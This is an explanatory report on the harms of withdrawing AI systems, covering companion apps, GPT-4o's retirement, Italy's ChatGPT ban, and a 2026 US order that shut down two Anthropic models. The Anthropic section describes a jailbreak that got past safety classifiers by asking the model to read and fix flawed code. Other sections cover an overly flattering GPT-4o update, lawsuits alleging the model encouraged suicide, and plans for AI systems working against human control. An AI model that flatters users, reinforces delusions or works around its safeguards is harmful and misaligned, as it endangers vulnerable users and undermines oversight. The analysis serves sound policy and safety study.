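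## What happened to users when AI systems were withdrawn or altered

Companies and governments have withdrawn or abruptly changed several AI systems that people relied on. Researchers have studied the effects through surveys, social media posts, natural experiments and a randomised trial. Some studies found grief and talk of suicide, while the trial found that people became slightly less lonely. Much of the difference arises because the methods reach different users.

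### Companion apps

The Replika app gives each user an AI companion, which about half of users treat as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions answered advances with "let's change the subject". Moderators of Reddit forums for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companions.

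*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the removal to 141 per day after it. Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the anger.

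The effect of the Replika changes on mental health is less certain. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as being about serious problems such as depression, and only 34 explicitly mentioned a struggle with mental health. Of the 100, 32 blamed such a struggle on the changes.

Because posts cannot establish causes, De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a scale up to 100, how much they would mourn.

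| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold and rejecting | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Being able to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter, but left it far higher than if nothing had changed. In a similar experiment with 302 users, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised mourning from 13.9 to 21.4. A developer that replaces a faulty companion with a better one may therefore still upset some users. These figures reflect people's guesses about how they would feel, so real updates may hurt more or less.

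Another companion app, Soulmate, closed later in 2023. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. According to Syracuse University, a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Responses from a small group of volunteers can show how badly a closure may affect someone, but not how common such reactions are.

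Most of the 58 users coped by recreating their companions on other platforms. That may have eased the loss, but after a dangerous app is closed, switching to another would be a risk offset, because the new app may be no safer.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They compared the language of Reddit posts after each change with the language predicted from earlier posts and unaffected forums. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. The rise was generally larger when a change removed features that sustained users' relationships with the AI, and on several measures it was also larger when the company gave users little help with the transition.

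The sample of 30 changes probably exaggerates the average effect. It includes only changes that cut off access to a companion altogether or drew a documented negative reaction, so updates that nobody minded are missing.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 an update made it too flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI went back to the previous version within days. Flattery can be a hazard because a model that agrees with everything may also agree with a delusion or a dangerous plan. The rollback did users almost no harm because it restored a version they had been using the week before. Even weak evidence of a hazard would therefore have justified it.

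On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates demand, because only paying users had regained access to the model. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands. Some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about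 losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a "huge blow". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it.

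Many users said the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes this. The Replika experiments suggest that people could still miss the model they knew even if the new ones were just as empathetic.

Users' posts about a change to an AI system overstate the average harm, because upset people are much more likely to write them. Suppose a change badly upsets 50 out of 1,000 users. If half of those 50 post about it, and only 2% of the others do, then 25 of the 44 people who post, or 57%, will be badly upset, compared with 5% of all users.

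Committed protesters also post repeatedly. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and those Wu studied averaged about ten per account. Lai adds that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. However, severe harm can go unrecorded, since a person in a crisis may stop posting.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Researchers used the sudden ban as a natural experiment. They measured the work of programmers on GitHub, a site that stores code and records every change to it:

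effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in similar countries over the same days

The first results suggested a short, sharp disruption. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France. Before the ban, a programmer with a listed employer or other organisation had roughly a 2.4% chance of releasing software on a given day. In Italy that chance fell by about half for the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that evade internet blocks, and the paper suggests that programmers lost time setting them up.

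The size of that fall is very uncertain, since the published standard error implies a range from about 10% to 90%. Three other measures of output showed no clear change, and programmers without a listed organisation showed no clear change on any measure.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 programmers and reaches a different conclusion. In the first four working days of the ban, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code than before, while experienced ones did slightly less routine work, such as fixing reported bugs. A plausible reason for the less experienced programmers' improvement is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023, and they took a long time to notice and correct the errors.

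Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and beginners' productivity fell the most. Programmers who lost access also took up fewer new programming languages.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to see the effect on software projects, which run in cycles of weeks. They may be right, but over a longer period, unrelated differences between countries are also more likely to affect the result. The two papers also measure output differently. Together they suggest that the ban did modest harm at most, but they do not establish who suffered it.

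The ban was also mild. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, stayed available, and anyone could evade the block with a virtual private network. ChatGPT was only four months old. Programmers now give AI far more of their work, so losing all their AI tools at once would probably do much more harm.

The ban may have affected other businesses too. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes how researchers compared the stock market values of Italian firms during the ban and concluded that the ban hurt productivity. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may have overestimated the damage.

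### Outages and planned breaks

Outages are another natural experiment, and they have become common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Four large AI apps had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

Share trading falls about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, according to a study summarised by Singapore Management University, and it falls more for companies that have just published news. This suggests that some investors use ChatGPT to digest news before they trade. It doesn't show that trading less left them worse off.

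In a diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to do without AI for four working days. The participants postponed tasks, accepted lower standards and sometimes worked overtime. They also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. A real shutdown could come during such a week, so the study probably understates the disruption.

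The best evidence on ordinary users comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty such services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. They also met more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Their emotional state and time spent working did not change detectably.

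This is good evidence that a planned two-week break does the typical user little harm. An overnight shutdown is different, because the participants knew when the break would end and had agreed in advance to go without AI for $40 a week. That offer would have put off people who could not manage without AI. Hours worked are also a poor measure of how much the participants got done.

The trial does not contradict the studies of companion apps, because most of its participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at least occasionally, but only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial was also too small to detect rare harm. If withdrawal seriously harmed one user in 1,000, probably none of the 306 people in the two-week group would have been seriously harmed.

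There is even less evidence from health care. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that patients may grieve when a mental-health chatbot disappears, and that the danger may be greater for the few who have delusions about it. These fears are reasonable, but the effects have not been measured. No study appears to have followed patients through the sudden loss of a hospital's AI system, or pupils through the loss of an AI tutor.

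### Harm from leaving a system running

While some users protested the loss of GPT-4o, other people blamed it for deaths. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits that November alleged that the model had led users into suicide or delusions. These allegations don't establish that the model caused a death, or how often it did so, but they describe a hazard a developer would have to weigh.

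Studies of chatbot users give some support to these concerns. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 283 people with mental-health problems, some of whom reported that companion chatbots had manipulated them or reinforced false beliefs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Like the posts about withdrawal, these studies can't easily separate the effects of a chatbot from the effects of the troubles that led people to it.

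The people most at risk from an AI system may also be the ones most hurt by its withdrawal. A warm, agreeable model attracts lonely users and may comfort them when they are distressed, but its agreeableness can also reinforce a delusion. OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A user's grief at losing a model is real harm, but it doesn't prove that the model was good for that user.

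In October 2025, Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. The decision followed a 14-year-old user's suicide and legal and regulatory pressure. Some young users found losing these chats highly distressing. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) still calls the ban "a much-needed intervention", and argues that companies do harm mainly by ending relationships abruptly and without support. That seems sensible, though no one has shown that the ban prevented more harm than it caused.

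### Why nobody has counted deaths

No published study appears to have measured deaths or diagnosed illness from withdrawing an AI system. Researchers have mostly studied what people wrote or how they said they felt. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on altered or lost AI companions, presents its conclusions as exploratory.

Any deaths caused by withdrawing a chatbot would be hard to detect. Replika had about 2.5 million active users. At the US suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, about 29 of them would die by suicide in an ordinary month. A withdrawal that raised the rate by a fifth would add six deaths, which is about as much as the monthly number would vary by chance. Researchers could find extra deaths after hurricane evacuations because nursing-home residents die at much higher rates and official records show where they lived, but no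 public record shows who used a chatbot.

A service as large as ChatGPT has enough users for such a study. OpenAI would have to let researchers link its accounts to health records, with users' consent, and compare people who lost a model with similar people who did not. The same data could show how many users the model harmed while it was running. Both figures are currently missing, so nobody can say whether retiring GPT-4o did more good than harm.

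### Notice, transition and preservation

Developers have begun to make withdrawals more gradual. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, compared with almost none the previous August. Companies and universities can turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, it said paying subscribers could keep using the previous model for three months.

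OpenAI also said that GPT-4o would remain available through its API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model. But Wu reports that the version closest to the one in ChatGPT left the API four days after the retirement, and that the newest dated version was from November 2024, so people who had grown used to the later model could not get it back.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised that for as long as it exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released to the public. This doesn't give users access to retired models, but the company could bring one back if withdrawing it turned out to be a mistake.

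Some evidence suggests that notice helps. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an immersive conversation with an AI ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. But notice did not prevent protest over GPT-4o. Wu found that posts peaked around the final retirement, perhaps because users had time to organise and knew that the model would probably not return this time.

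Giving notice also does harm when the hazard is serious. If a model is encouraging suicide, two weeks' warning leaves users exposed for two more weeks. A developer could instead block the dangerous conversations at once, stop new users from joining, and give existing users time and support before closing the service. OpenAI tried something similar in September 2025, when it began routing sensitive conversations to other models even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Many #keep4o posts complained about such interventions, but users could still use GPT-4o for everything else.

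## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. OpenAI chose when to retire GPT-4o, but the government forced this withdrawal. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the US government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model.

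### The models and the bypass

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that appear to involve help with a cyberattack.

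A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic said at the launch that it could not rule out either kind. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a narrow jailbreak would usually expose only something harmless.

Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a jailbreak within days of the release and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

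| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
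| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use |

### How much warning Anthropic had

The order took effect immediately, and the two sides disagree about how much warning came before it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company source says that the 1 p.m. caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, which would mean a little over four hours' warning. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

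David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Accounts also differ on how quickly Anthropic responded. Politico reported that Amodei took the call after about 75 minutes, according to Digital Today, while the source told Fox Business that company executives were in touch within 15.

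In all of these accounts, the government issued a binding order less than two days after Jassy's call. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times before the release and that they had not objected.

### The evidence for the hazard

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. That night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had also seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known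 flaws.

Anthropic's later account adds that Fable 5 once wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong business interest in the outcome. But outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat them, and one who had read it, Katie Moussouris, broadly agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Officials gave Fox Business a far more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

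The government does not appear to have published evidence for that account. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

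### How a ban on some users became a shutdown

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply that evening only by cutting off Americans too.

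Officials may not have minded the total shutdown, which was close to what they originally wanted. Both sides say officials had already asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down altogether.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such letters about computer chips bound for China, but had never sent one this broad. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

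Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that neither ground had ever supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that a foreign company could copy much of a model's ability by training its own on that model's answers. It finds this argument strained, because the department has said that potential access alone to a technology does not count as releasing it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

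An order can be unlawful and still avert harm, but the unusual procedure may have made this one cruder. Kessler said is-informed letters, unlike export licences, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. A wider review might have revealed that Anthropic couldn't separate its users, though it would have taken time.

### Harms attributed to the shutdown

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them can have come to depend on it in three days, and the company's other models stayed available. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made this point in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). He thought pulling the established Opus 4.8 instead would have caused serious outages around the world, because most companies have never tested what happens when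 their software has to switch to a different model. Customers lost access for about 18 days, but nobody appears to have measured how much work they lost.

Stamos also organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which argued that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signers' view deserves weight, but the letter doesn't estimate how many flaws went unfixed because of the order.

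Some of these figures come from *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the flaws, about 6%, had been patched. With a backlog that large, a two- or three-week pause in the search for new flaws may have delayed few repairs. The order also did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to it.

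Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter contradicts itself. The signatories said that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that losing them was dangerous. If attackers could do the same work with GPT-5.5, so could most defenders. Both statements could be true if Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at the attacks its safeguards let through but much better at defensive work. Still, the smaller its advantage over other models, the less harm the shutdown could have prevented and the less it could have hurt defenders.

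Foreign governments' public statements of doubt are well documented. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. It is unknown whether any government or company changed supplier as a result. Stamos expected many customers to keep a freely downloadable model as a backup, which would be an added burden but would make the next shutdown less harmful.

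### The government's case

The government could rely on Anthropic's own description of Mythos. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), Sacks argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, Mythos's hacking abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that public evidence of those abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

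The jailbreak that Amazon reported was narrow, but officials had no way to know on 12 June whether someone would soon widen it. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. Switching off the model afterwards can't undo a successful attack on a power grid or a bank. The shutdown was easy to reverse and came when few people yet relied on the model. All of this lowers the probability of danger needed to justify acting.

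Officials may also have worried about who was using Mythos. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told it that about 50 more had been added. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak.

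The government also says it tried a milder measure first. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. That would be a graduated response if Anthropic knew enough about the problem to fix it, which the company denies. Anthropic's attitude was relevant to how soon a fix would come, but it did not change how dangerous the jailbreak was.

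The talks led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested it before Fable 5 returned. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover.

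Some of these commitments extend earlier cooperation, but the order probably sped them up. The new classifier is weaker evidence that the shutdown was necessary, because according to Anthropic, CAISI also judged the old safeguards extremely strong.

### Accusations of a political motive

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. It wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national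 security.

Sacks replied that anyone who connected the order with the earlier disputes was wrong, and that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. An official told Axios that the government did not treat other companies' models as threats, because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

The government later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which supports the claim that the government was worried about hacking ability in general. But it treated OpenAI more gently. Politics could explain the difference, and so could the fact that GPT-5.6 was not yet public and OpenAI agreed to the request. Even a vindictive order can avert harm, so the government's motive is a separate question from the order's effect.

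### What would settle whether it did more good than harm

People who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could use other models during the shutdown, so the harm it averted depends on the difference between them:

averted harm = attempted attacks × (success rate with Fable 5 − success rate with the best alternative) × harm per successful attack

If Anthropic's tests are representative, the term in brackets was about zero for the reported jailbreak, and the shutdown prevented almost no harm. If someone had found a universal jailbreak during those 18 days, the difference might have been large. Krikorian reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a simulated multi-step attack, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to show a real difference between the two, and Mythos 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview.

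Better data could exist. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so in June it could have searched it for other uses of the jailbreak before the shutdown. Independent testers could give the same attack tasks to a jailbroken Fable 5 and to its rivals. To measure the harm done by the shutdown, Glasswing partners could report how many flaws they found and fixed each week. Those that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June could then be compared with those that had to wait, although the government did not choose the first group at random.

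Four members of the House of Representatives asked for some of this information on 18 June in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their 12 questions included what technical tests supported the decision, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. The answers would also help show whether the decision was reasonable on 12 June, regardless of its later effects.

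### Whether a narrower measure was available

A narrower order was clearly possible for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic already had a list of Mythos users, many of whom the government had approved. Lutnick could have exempted the least controversial of them in his first letter, unless he had specific reasons to distrust them.

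Fable 5 is a harder case, because it had too many users to vet. For a few days, Anthropic could perhaps have had Opus 4.8 handle every request to review or repair code, and left Fable 5 running for everything else. This would have annoyed programmers and relied on the same kind of classifier that Amazon had just got past. But a filter that blocks a whole category of work is probably harder to get past than one meant to separate good requests from bad. As in the hospital example, the shutdown could have been better than doing nothing but worse than this restriction.

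Export controls were poorly suited to such a selective restriction, as was the 2010 rule against flying through any ash. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls them a "blunt tool". Stamos contrasted the order with the grounding of an aircraft, where the manufacturer learns from written rules what is wrong and what it must do before the aircraft can fly again. He proposed restricting only the ability to produce complete, working attacks. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear procedures.

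### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners at the government's request. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI reported that Sol, the most capable version, had found flaws in web browsers during tests but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

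Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, after 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.

The delay to GPT-5.6 addressed a similar hazard with much less disruption, because nobody lost a tool they were already using. This strongly supports testing models before release, though testing will not catch every problem. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards too, and Amazon still found a way around them. There is also no public evidence of how much harm the delay averted.

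*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who describe the result as an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no right of appeal. The framework Trump had signed on 2 June was voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. This may encourage developers to cooperate before a release. It could also discourage them from reporting jailbreaks if they expect a report to lead to a shutdown.

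On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. On 9 July, Mythos 5 was still available only to a small set of American organisations.

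## Emergency plans, laws and exercises for AI incidents

In June 2026, no published rules covered what would justify shutting down Fable 5, which users to exempt or when service could resume. An emergency plan settles such questions before an incident. Researchers have written several plans for AI, and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws on emergency shutdown. Most of these documents say that switching off an AI system can do harm, but few give officials a way to weigh that harm against the hazard.

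### Graduated measures

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early plan for developers that discover a danger after releasing a model. It describes five kinds of measure.

| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Bar people suspected of misuse, or admit only approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop the model from setting its own sub-goals |
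| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power, or destroy it |

They offer this range partly to limit the harm the response itself causes. They warn that a full shutdown could break software that customers have built on the model and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They expect shutdowns to become harder as more people depend on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users relied on either.

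O'Brien and colleagues don't estimate this harm or suggest how large a hazard must be to outweigh it. Their main advice is to set a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. This agrees with the break-even rule, because a measure that does little harm takes little evidence to justify. But a developer can't set the thresholds well on its own, because it can see how often hospitals use its model but not what happens to patients when the model stops.

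Exempting some customers from a protective measure makes it less harmful but may also make it less effective, as two of their invented incidents illustrate. In one, a developer caps requests for everyone except emergency services, energy companies and other safety-critical customers that it has approved in advance. In the other, outsiders have learnt to get past the model's safeguards. The developer considers keeping the approved customers connected but decides not to, because attackers could take over their accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or human staff.

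A developer that has guaranteed its customers a minimum level of service may feel pressure to restart a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include an exception for emergencies. They also want developers to settle refunds in advance, so that the expense does not deter a necessary shutdown. All of this works only while the developer controls access, because nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

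### Loss of control

If people lose control of an AI system, switching off one company's service may not be enough, and governments might have to act on the infrastructure the system runs on. RAND, a US research organisation, published a preparedness framework for such emergencies in July 2025. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that the framework emphasises organisational readiness and coordination between many parties. Coordination matters for limiting the harm done by the response, because the officials who understand the hazard seldom know what a shutdown would do to a hospital or a food distributor.

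Gruetzemacher's own framework sorts measures into three classes.

| Class | Measures | Expected harm of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, at most closing one data centre | No significant loss of critical infrastructure |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks, recalling autonomous robots | Severe economic damage, and possibly a collapse of supply chains if it lasts for days |
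| 2 | Shutting down electricity and industrial production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people through medical care, food and water |

The framework also separates accidents from hostile behaviour. In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases. These are automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset, like those that halt share trading during a crash. Disconnecting the systems from one another should end the problem.

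If an AI system is deliberately working against human control, officials would instead escalate step by step, authorising each measure and keeping it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Lifting a measure too early could bring back the danger.

A circuit breaker may do harm for only minutes or hours, whereas

harm of escalation = harm per day × days until officials can verify that it is safe to stop

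Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, so the number of days verification would take is unknown. It could take a long time, and that time could account for most of the harm. Officials may also not know at first whether they face an accident or a hostile system, and the framework does not explain how to tell.

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of measures once the damage from an incident exceeds roughly the damage that the measures themselves would do. This would keep officials from shutting down a power grid over a minor fault. No other plan or bill discussed here ties the decision to act so directly to the harm of the response.

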